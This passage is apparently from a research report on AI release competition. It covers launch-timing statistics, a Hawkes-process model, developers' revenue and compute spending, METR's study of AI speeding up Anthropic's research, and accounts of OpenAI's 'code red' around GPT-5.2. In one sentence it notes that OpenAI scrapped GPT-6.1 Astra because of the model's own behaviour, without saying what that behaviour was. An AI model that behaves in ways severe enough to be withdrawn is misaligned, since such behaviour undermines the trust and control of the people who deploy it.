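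The uneven pattern fits causes inside each company better than it fits the trigger claim, because releases that pushed every rival to hurry would probably speed up most of them. SwiftAlerts suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI use their own coding tools to build their next models, so each release speeds up the next one from the same company. It concedes that more money or a decision to ship more often would produce the same curve. The trigger claim could still hold in a narrower form, with Anthropic and OpenAI responding mainly to each other.

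More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose along a roughly straight line, at 14 points a year, while the number of releases in Segreto's data went from 12 in 2024 to 23 in just over half of 2026. Progress was fairly steady, but companies released it in smaller steps. Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 in November is about five points above that line, near the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range, so progress may have sped up since June. On the Artificial Analysis index, Tunguz found a median of about 3.5 months between gains of three points or more, far longer than the gaps between launches.

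According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI's table lists 17 record-setting models for that period, and eight of them were OpenAI models that overtook another OpenAI model.

### How often rivals would coincide by chance

If companies release models at random and independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per day, the chance of no release for *t* days is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. The median gap is the *t* at which this chance equals one half, which is ln 2/λ. A median gap of 11 days therefore gives λ = 0.693/11, or about 0.063 releases a day (23 a year). The average gap is longer, at about 16 days, because a few random gaps are very long.

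If five companies are equally active, rivals account for four fifths of the releases that follow any given one. The chance that a rival releases something within a week is then 1 − *e*<sup>−0.8 × 0.063 × 7</sup>, or about 30%, and the chance within 24 hours is about 5%. With 23 releases a year, such a 24-hour pair would occur roughly once a year without any triggering. Only about half of those pairs would share a calendar date, since the others would fall on either side of midnight.

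Epoch AI's table lists three days in 2026 when two of the five American companies released models on the same date. OpenAI and Anthropic did so on February 5, Anthropic and xAI on February 17, and OpenAI and Meta on July 9. The table ends on August 13, so it leaves out the launches of September 22. In *7/9*, a daily newsletter, mtslive called July 9 the biggest release day in a long time.

However, the three shared dates come from a long list of launches and should not be compared with a rate from a short one. Epoch AI's table has 26 launches by these companies in the first 225 days of 2026, nearly twice as many as an 11-day median implies. For any two companies, the number of shared dates expected by chance is the product of their launch counts divided by the number of days. Summed over all ten pairs, this gives 1.2. Counting only the 161 weekdays, since no company launched at a weekend,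 raises the expected number to 1.6.

The companies also prefer certain weekdays. Of the 26 launches, eleven fell on a Thursday, nine on a Tuesday and none on a Monday. If each company kept to that pattern but otherwise chose dates at random, the expected number of shared dates would be about 2.7, and the table has 3. The weekday pattern probably also explains why seven of the 22 gaps between launch days were exactly 12 days long, since six of them ran from a Thursday to a Tuesday.

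A week is a better test than a day because it gives a company time to respond with a model it has already built. At the launch rates in Epoch AI's table, about 52% of launches should have had a rival's launch on the same day or in the next seven days by chance. The actual figure was 14 of 25, or 56%, excluding the last launch because the table doesn't cover the week after it. With so few launches, the random error is about ten percentage points, so the four-point difference could easily be chance.

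Claude Opus 5 came out eight days after Kimi K3, which led commentators to suspect Anthropic of holding finished models in reserve. Anthropic had seven launches in those 225 days, so by the same arithmetic, the chance that it would release something in any given eight days was about 22%. At that rate, the timing alone is not good evidence of a reserve, though it doesn't rule one out.

These figures also depend on whose dates one uses. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.5 to April 23, 2026 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to April 24. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic tests of AI trail the best models, dates GPT-5.5 to April 24, when it became available to developers through OpenAI's API. The two models therefore count as same-day launches only if a study uses the later date for GPT-5.5.

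The weakest assumption is that releases come at a constant rate. In Epoch AI's table, none of the five companies released anything between December 17, 2025 and February 5, 2026. At the average rate for 2026, the chance of no releases in a given 50-day stretch is about 0.3%. Five launches followed in the next two weeks. The year-end holidays probably explain at least part of the gap, and launches that miss December happen later instead. A rate that rises and falls like this produces more close pairs than a constant one, even if no company is reacting to another.

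*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when people in China spend a lot of time online, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all launching models. According to the paper, each laboratory picks this period because it expects its competitors to pick it too. That is a reaction to rivals, but not to any particular release. The paper adds that Western releases "followed in quick succession", including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. By Epoch AI's dates, however, both came out on February 5, before Zhipu's GLM-5 on February 11 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on February 16.

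### A model in which releases trigger releases

The chance calculation can show that dates are closer together than random ones would be, but it cannot estimate how much triggering there is. Statisticians would normally estimate that with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The review *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) describes earthquakes and finance as the model's best-developed uses. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, which can have aftershocks of their own.

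Applied to AI, the expected rate of releases at time *t* would be:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ α·exp(−β(*t* − *t*<sub>i</sub>))

Here μ is the background rate at which companies would release models if none reacted to earlier releases, and the sum runs over all earlier releases, at times *t*<sub>i</sub>. Each release immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. With β = 0.1 per day, for example, half of the increase is gone after about seven days.

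The branching ratio, α/β, is the average number of releases that each release directly triggers. It is the extra rate that one release contributes, added up over all later days. If α = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, so 100 releases that would have happened anyway trigger 20 more, those 20 trigger 4, those 4 trigger 0.8, and so on. The total is 100 × 1/(1 − 0.2) = 125, so triggering raises the pace by 25%. A ratio of 0.5 would double the pace, and at a ratio of 1 or more, the average number of triggered releases would not shrink from one round to the next. If the chain version of the trigger claim is about the number of releases, it means that this ratio is well above zero.

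The 25% assumes that the triggered releases are extra ones. If a company only brings forward a launch it had already planned, the Hawkes process will tend to count it as triggered, although the year's total stays the same. So a branching ratio of 0.2 estimated from dates is closer to an upper limit on the increase in pace than to a measure of it, at least if nothing else is causing the releases to cluster.

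Release dates need a slightly different version of the model, because the ordinary form assumes that two events never happen at exactly the same moment. Release lists record only the day, and same-day releases are the events of interest. Brisley (2025), in *Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes*, developed versions for data recorded at regular intervals, such as days. One of them models incidents in a secure psychiatric hospital and gives special treatment to rare severe incidents, because those prompt a response from the whole hospital. A model of AI releases could do the same for launches that take first place on a major index, which presumably worry rivals more than a cheaper version of an old model does.

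No published study appears to have fitted a Hawkes process to AI releases. The closest statistical work is *Racing to Release*, the study of derivative models on Hugging Face. It found that derivative models received more recognition the sooner they came out after their base model, which gives developers a reason to hurry, but it did not test whether one release triggers another.

There is too little data to fit the model well. The simple version has three unknowns, but the trigger claim is about rivals, so the model has to separate a company's effect on others from its effect on itself. For example, OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-5.4 twelve days after the main one, which has nothing to do with competition. With five companies there are 25 such effects, 20 of them between rivals, and Epoch AI's table has only 26 launches for 2026. Pooling all the rivals into one effect would help,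 but 26 launches would still be too few. A ratio of 0.2 with quick responses would raise the share of launches that a rival follows within a week from 52% to about 60%. Detecting that difference with any confidence would take something like 150 launches, or nearly four years at the 2026 pace, and the industry would change in that time.

Researchers could get more data by using a wider list, such as Keenable's 223 models or the 338 in *Beyond Passing Tests*. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives only the month of each release, so it can't show which developer followed another within a week. Wider lists also include more minor models, whose release dates rivals probably ignore, and these would dilute any real effect among the flagships.

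### Why a good fit would not settle the question

Even with thousands of releases, it would be hard to use a Hawkes process to distinguish triggering from a common cause, such as new chips that reach every company in the same quarter. If the background rate μ is constant, the model can fit the bunched dates only with a higher α, which would wrongly indicate triggering. The February launches after a quiet January would have the same effect.

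The usual fix is to let μ change over time, so that busy seasons count as background. The analyst then has to choose how quickly it may change. If μ can change from week to week, it will also absorb real responses, which take weeks, and the estimated triggering will shrink towards zero. If it can change only from year to year, releases clustered by chips and holidays will still look like responses. The dates alone can't show which choice is right, so two careful statisticians could get quite different ratios from the same list.

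Two other kinds of reaction don't fit the model. A company may release early because it expects a rival's launch, as Google's competitors could have done with Gemini 4, and the model then attributes the influence to the wrong company. A company may also postpone a launch to avoid competing for attention. In the standard form, described in nLab's *Hawkes process*, an event can't lower the rate of later events, so the model can't represent a release that delays another.

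The most useful extra data would be the companies' planned release dates. Comparing a developer's internal schedule from the day before a rival's launch with its schedule a week later would show whether its next release date had moved. Launches slip for many reasons (Google missed June with Gemini 3.5 Pro), so changes just after a rival's launch would have to be compared with changes in weeks without one. If dates moved earlier clearly more often after rivals' launches, that would be good evidence for the date version of the claim. An outside auditor could collect the schedules and publish only the average shift, to protect the companies' plans. This would still miss reactions to launches that everyone expected, unless the schedules went back several months.

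Shocks that directly affect only one company, unlike a general chip shortage, offer another test of whether releases trigger one another. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's own behaviour, not a competitor's actions. If rivals' releases were partly responses to OpenAI's, some of their launches should have come later than planned, or not at all. One such case proves little, but a few dozen might prove more.

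Even if a new chip eventually reaches every company, differences in when it arrives can help separate its effect from that of rivals' releases. Suppose Google gets the chip in March, OpenAI in June and Anthropic in September. If chips drive the releases, each company should speed up some months after its own delivery. If releases trigger releases, OpenAI and Anthropic should speed up soon after Google's first launch on the new chips, before they have any. Delivery dates are commercially sensitive, but suppliers, landlords and power companies also know them, so outsiders may be able to estimate them more easily than launch plans.

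## Money and computing power: what a lead earns and what the next model needs

Anthropic applied to list its shares on October 26, 2026, and its filing is the fullest public record of what a frontier developer earns and spends. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts its 2026 revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. If a company's sales depend on being ahead, revenue on this scale gives it an obvious motive to hurry when a rival overtakes it.

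### What being ahead is worth

Anthropic's filing told investors that each new version of Claude had increased sales, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But that share mostly measures how quickly customers upgrade. Spending by a firm that moves from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 counts towards the 80% even if the firm would have kept paying for Opus 5. Anthropic also releases a new model every month or so, which means much of its range is always less than six months old.

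Anthropic's sales also don't closely follow its position on the leaderboards. Its models led the Artificial Analysis index from June until early September 2026, which covers most of the third quarter. Yet sales growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames users' dislike of several Opus models, the data retention rules attached to Fable and the strength of GPT-6 Astra, and mentions claims of a seasonal lull. Astra came out on September 3, less than a month before the quarter ended, so it can't explain much of the slowdown by itself.

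The lead in revenue has changed hands more slowly than the lead on benchmarks. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts OpenAI's at $5.5 billion and Anthropic's at about $1 billion at the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's reached $47 billion in May 2026. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business revenue by that spring, after its coding tool went viral, and OpenAI had reportedly missed its own revenue and user targets. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. A popular coding product that improved over many releases seems to explain Anthropic's gains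 better than any single launch.

Customers can leave easily, at least in principle. IT departments told Axios that they were avoiding long commitments to any one model, and several Wall Street banks wanted to offer their staff more than one. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. So far, most have increased it. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even counting those who left. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cautions that this doesn't guarantee further growth.

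Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, has some of the best data on switching. Open models' share of the text on the platform rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, but Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the money, according to TechCentral.ie. Developers presumably sent bulk work to open models and paid a premium for Claude on harder work. Vercel's users chose a service built for switching, so they probably change models more readily than large firms do.

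How long a developer can charge a premium depends on how quickly others catch up. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by TechCentral.ie. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reach the capability of frontier models within a year. It concludes that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, so it has to build better models or offer better services around them.

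Holding back a finished model is therefore expensive. Eighty percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $4.5 billion a month, so if a month's delay cost the company a tenth of that, it would lose about $450 million. The tenth is an assumption, and the true share could be far smaller when the older model is still the best available. A rival's release would raise it by giving customers a better alternative. Lost revenue is thus a plausible mechanism for both the date version and the testing version of the trigger claim, although it puts some pressure on developers even when no rival has released anything.

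### The price war of 2026

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. Gulf News' *Rival AI labs roll out cheaper, faster models* reported that GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna $0.10 and $0.50, half the promotional prices of the models they replaced. OpenAI had already cut the price of one of its flagships by 80% in July.

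In *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card company Ramp, said the two companies were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit. The companies said their models had become cheaper to run and that they were passing on the savings. Both explanations can be true, since lower running costs allow a company to cut prices and competition puts pressure on it to do so.

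The effect of a price war on the speed of development is less clear. The filing warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If models become interchangeable, customers will buy the cheapest, and the surest way to charge more will be to offer a better one, so developers will have a reason to build it sooner. But lower prices also leave them less income to build it with, unless customers use the models more. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, expects usage to rise, and told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

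### How investors react to a rival's release

Share prices react within hours, so economists can examine the effect of a launch with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of the day's movement that the market does not explain:

AR = *R* − (α + β*R*<sub>m</sub>)

Here *R* is the share's return on the day, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market doesn't move.

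The best-known case is Nvidia's 17% fall on Monday, January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The S&P 500 index fell about 1.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moved twice as far as the index, so that β is 2 and α is near zero, it would be expected to fall 3%, leaving an abnormal return of −14%. That figure understates the abnormal fall, because Nvidia made up more than 6% of the index and caused about one point of the index's decline. The other stocks accounted for only about half a point, which puts the abnormal return nearer −16%.

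R1's parameters and technical paper were public from the first day, but the shares fell only a week later, around the time that DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. Investors may have been reacting to the publicity as much as to the model. The method is of little use for Kimi K3 in July 2026, because too much other news arrived in the same days.

An abnormal return also reflects what investors expected, in this case weaker demand for chips, and companies can act differently. On February 4, 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that it would invest about $75 billion that year, mostly in servers and data centres, up from about $52 billion in 2024. Nobody outside Alphabet knows what it would have announced without R1, but it still planned a large increase despite investors' doubts.

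### Why more compute gives better models

Adding compute has been the most dependable way to improve a model, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling compute the key to AI progress. In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its error is large when it gave little probability to the token that came next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts this error by about the same proportion, a relationship known as a power law.

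Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at Google's laboratory DeepMind, refined the relation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

Error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*. No model can remove the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable, but a bigger model and more text shrink the other two terms.

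Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a removable error of 0.084 + 0.163, or 0.247. Using ten times the compute, with the model and the text each about 3.2 times larger, lowers this by about 29%, to 0.057 + 0.118, or 0.175. Another tenfold increase removes about 29% of what is left, so halving the removable error takes about 100 times the compute.

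By the same formula, a company that added 20% more compute to a training run after seeing a rival's model would cut the removable error by less than 3%. Using twice the rival's compute would make that error about 10% lower than the rival's. Reductions this small have accompanied large gains in ability, but nobody can calculate a benchmark score from the formula. It also covers only pre-training, while developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning.

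Developers have raised compute by far larger factors than these. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. That is a 25-fold increase in a little over two years. Figures for the leading models of 2026 are mostly guesses of around 10<sup>27</sup>.

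Compute does not fully explain the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of progress since 2023 and found that three had sped up. The best fit used one trend for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. The shared method looks like a common cause of these gains, but it may also have spread because rivals saw that OpenAI's model worked. If so, OpenAI's release sped up others by teaching rivals something as well as by putting pressure on them.

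### How far ahead companies order their compute

Anthropic's spending shows how quickly costs have grown. The 2023 and third-quarter compute figures below come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the 2025 figure from Mowshowitz's account of the filing, and the early 2026 figure from The Indian Express.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
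| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $1,056 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.3 billion | $159 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | nearly $60 |

Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole of the first half. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Google is also raising money for compute, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited Google's plan to raise $80 billion as a reason Anthropic's lead could be short.

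Companies sign contracts for most of this capacity years before they use it. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic listed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations and estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Other tallies are lower, including TechCentral.ie's figure of at least $417 billion, which leaves out contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. That figure equals nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026 but about six years at the third-quarter pace, which shows how much the company's finances depend on continued growth.

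A new data centre needs land, a power connection, buildings and chips, and usually takes one to three years to complete. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs several months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips. Once the data centre is ready, the developer needs perhaps three months for pre-training and another three for later training and testing. If a rival's launch in November 2026 persuaded a company to order a new data centre for a much larger model, that model would be unlikely to come out before the middle of 2028.

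Renting existing chips is much quicker. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic agreed between May and October 2026 to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for capacity that it expected to have in full by December. The wait was therefore two to seven months. SpaceXAI will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at the third-quarter pace. On the same schedule, a company reacting to a November 2026 launch could release its new model in the second half of 2027. However, few suppliers have that much spare capacity, so most companies could not do the same at once.

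A company can also move chips it already has from customers or experiments to a training run. That takes days, but it reduces sales and slows research. So a rival's launch last month can change when a company releases its next model, but it has little influence on how big that model is. It can affect chip orders for the model after that, but this effect will be hard to see because several other launches will have happened by then.

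Two of Anthropic's suppliers, SpaceXAI and Google, are also its rivals. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic and will supply it with about $114.5 billion of cloud computing, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. When Claude sells well, Google earns money as a shareholder and supplier but loses customers for Gemini, which presumably makes it less eager to beat Anthropic. But Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that cloud providers might favour their own models on pricing or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

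A company can, however, quickly release a model it has already finished. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR listed three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had ended, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One of them could be the model that Anthropic released four days later as Fable 5.2, and others may be prototypes that it never meant to sell. Still, the version of the trigger claim about release dates requires companies to have finished but unreleased models, and at least one company had them.

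### Models that speed up their successors

METR's list came from an unusually close study of whether AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined the company's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers a tester can check. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

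The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the jump since then, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

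METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Staff reported much bigger effects in informal polls. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Self-reports like these are often too generous, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time. Waiting for experiments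 to run is probably part of the work that doesn't speed up.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His defence implies that Anthropic thinks competitors could speed up by learning how the company works.

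The result bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a filing in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 it said that it had met the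 threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

AI-assisted research gives companies a reason to speed up even without a rival or a release. The gains in METR's study came from internal models that customers could not use. A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons can therefore still use it to build the next one faster, without the public seeing a release. In its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The testing version of the claim predicts the same outcome but gives a different cause.

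Rivalry can still be why a company automates its research. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models build their successors, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In a prospectus, companies list nearly every danger their lawyers can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence of what drives their decisions. METR also examined only one company. The lower figure for all developers together may mean that the others are accelerating less.

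### What customers gain, and what is left for caution

Customers have benefited greatly from falling AI prices over the past few years. In September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over that period.

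Other estimates vary widely. Morningstar found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, or about sevenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found token prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It cites another that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold for a harder one. The cost of a task can fall more slowly than the price of a token because newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer.

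Competition only partly explains falling prices. Better chips and more efficient methods would cut a monopolist's costs too. Competition mainly affects how much of the savings customers receive, since a single dominant supplier could keep most of them. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that one laboratory becoming dominant would be the bigger worry, because large customers could not shop around and AI might spread more slowly through the economy.

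Anthropic doesn't seem short of money for caution yet, despite the objection that falling prices leave less of it. The company had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, and about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Testing costs little by comparison, and METR's whole investigation needed only two or three people at a time. Delay is more expensive, and falling prices make a company more dependent on its newest models. If the price of a given level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, revenue stays level only if customers use 13 times as much of it or move to newer models that cost more.

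Anthropic must pay for most of its compute whether or not customers use it, which adds to that dependence. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its safety measures may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, according to TechCentral.ie. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic also disclosed there that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic could afford that delay, but a company with the same bills and much less cash might have gone ahead.

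## Case reports of releases that answered a rival

A company loses sales when a rival is ahead, which gives it a reason to release its next model sooner. Only people who saw the launch plans know whether companies act on that reason, and some have talked to reporters. Their accounts are most useful when they include the planned launch date, what changed after the rival's release and how far the launch moved. It also matters who the source is and whether the company agrees with the account. Almost no published account covers all of this, and the planned date is most often missing.

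### Gemini 3, the "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to Business Chief's *Why Has Sam Altman Declared Code Red Over Google's Gemini 3?* OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3.

Altman's memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that an expanded shopping service also had to wait. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused the Sora 2 video app and some longer-term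 research. OpenAI expected the emergency to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second big product update.

The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI Competitors’ Gains* reported that Altman also promised staff a new reasoning model the following week that would beat Gemini. So OpenAI already had the model and a planned launch week when he declared the code red. The memo can't have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.2 and probably didn't set its release date. But OpenAI could have changed its plans in the 13 days between Gemini 3's release and the memo.

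According to The Verge's sources, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought the launch forward under competitive pressure. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* reports that some employees asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. Both reports relied on anonymous sources.

OpenAI disputed this at a press briefing on launch day. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages of training, told reporters that the company had talked about that specific week "many months ago", according to VentureBeat. *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (Axios, 2025) reported that executives also said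 it would be incorrect to view GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 at all.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Simo denied that the code red determined the launch week, which could be true even if OpenAI changed the date in late November. Schwarzer said the company had discussed that week months earlier, but not that it was still the plan the day before Gemini 3 came out. OpenAI might have first aimed for that week, slipped to later in December and then gone back to the original date when Google launched. Only the broad denial contradicts The Verge. The executives supported that denial by saying how long they had worked on the model, which is a good explanation of why the model exists but does little to explain why it came out on December 11.

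There is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 existed before the code red. Its training data ran to August 31, eleven weeks before Gemini 3. By launch day, outside customers, including the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had been testing it for "several weeks". If "several" means at least three, testing had begun by November 20, two days after Google's release, so OpenAI had probably finished or nearly finished the model by the time Gemini 3 appeared.

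Both sides had reasons to shade their accounts. OpenAI faced several lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, including one filed on the day of the launch, and critics accused it of rushing models to market. Admitting haste would have been damaging. Employees who wanted more time and didn't get it might have exaggerated the haste, and engineers often want more time even when nobody has changed the schedule. But The Verge reported the model's timing before OpenAI announced it, so its sources evidently knew something about the release schedule.

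If The Verge was right, OpenAI probably launched a week or two earlier than planned. If it had planned to launch in the last full working week before Christmas, December 15 to 19, it moved the date up by four to eight days. Even if it had planned to launch on New Year's Eve, it moved the date up by only 20 days.

The reallocation of staff probably had larger effects. It delayed the advertising, shopping and agent projects. OpenAI also postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December to the first quarter of 2026, although it attributed this to work on estimating users' ages. On December 16 it launched a new image generator, which Altman had made a priority in the memo after the success of Google's Nano Banana image tool. OpenAI did not release a new frontier model in late January. Epoch AI's table lists the company's next one on February 5.

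Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT less than OpenAI first feared, according to Okemwa in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from just over 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, but Gemini 3 was available for less than half of November, so it can't be responsible for all of the fall. GPT-5.2 didn't clearly win back the lead, since it tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 73 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

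### ChatGPT and Google's Bard

Three years earlier, Google had declared a code red. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Fortune (2025) wrote that Google was racing to catch up "practically overnight." Google had already presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 and had let small groups of outsiders try it. According to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more careful than a small startup because people trusted its answers.

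On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a small version of LaMDA, and gave it to a group of testers. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT came out.

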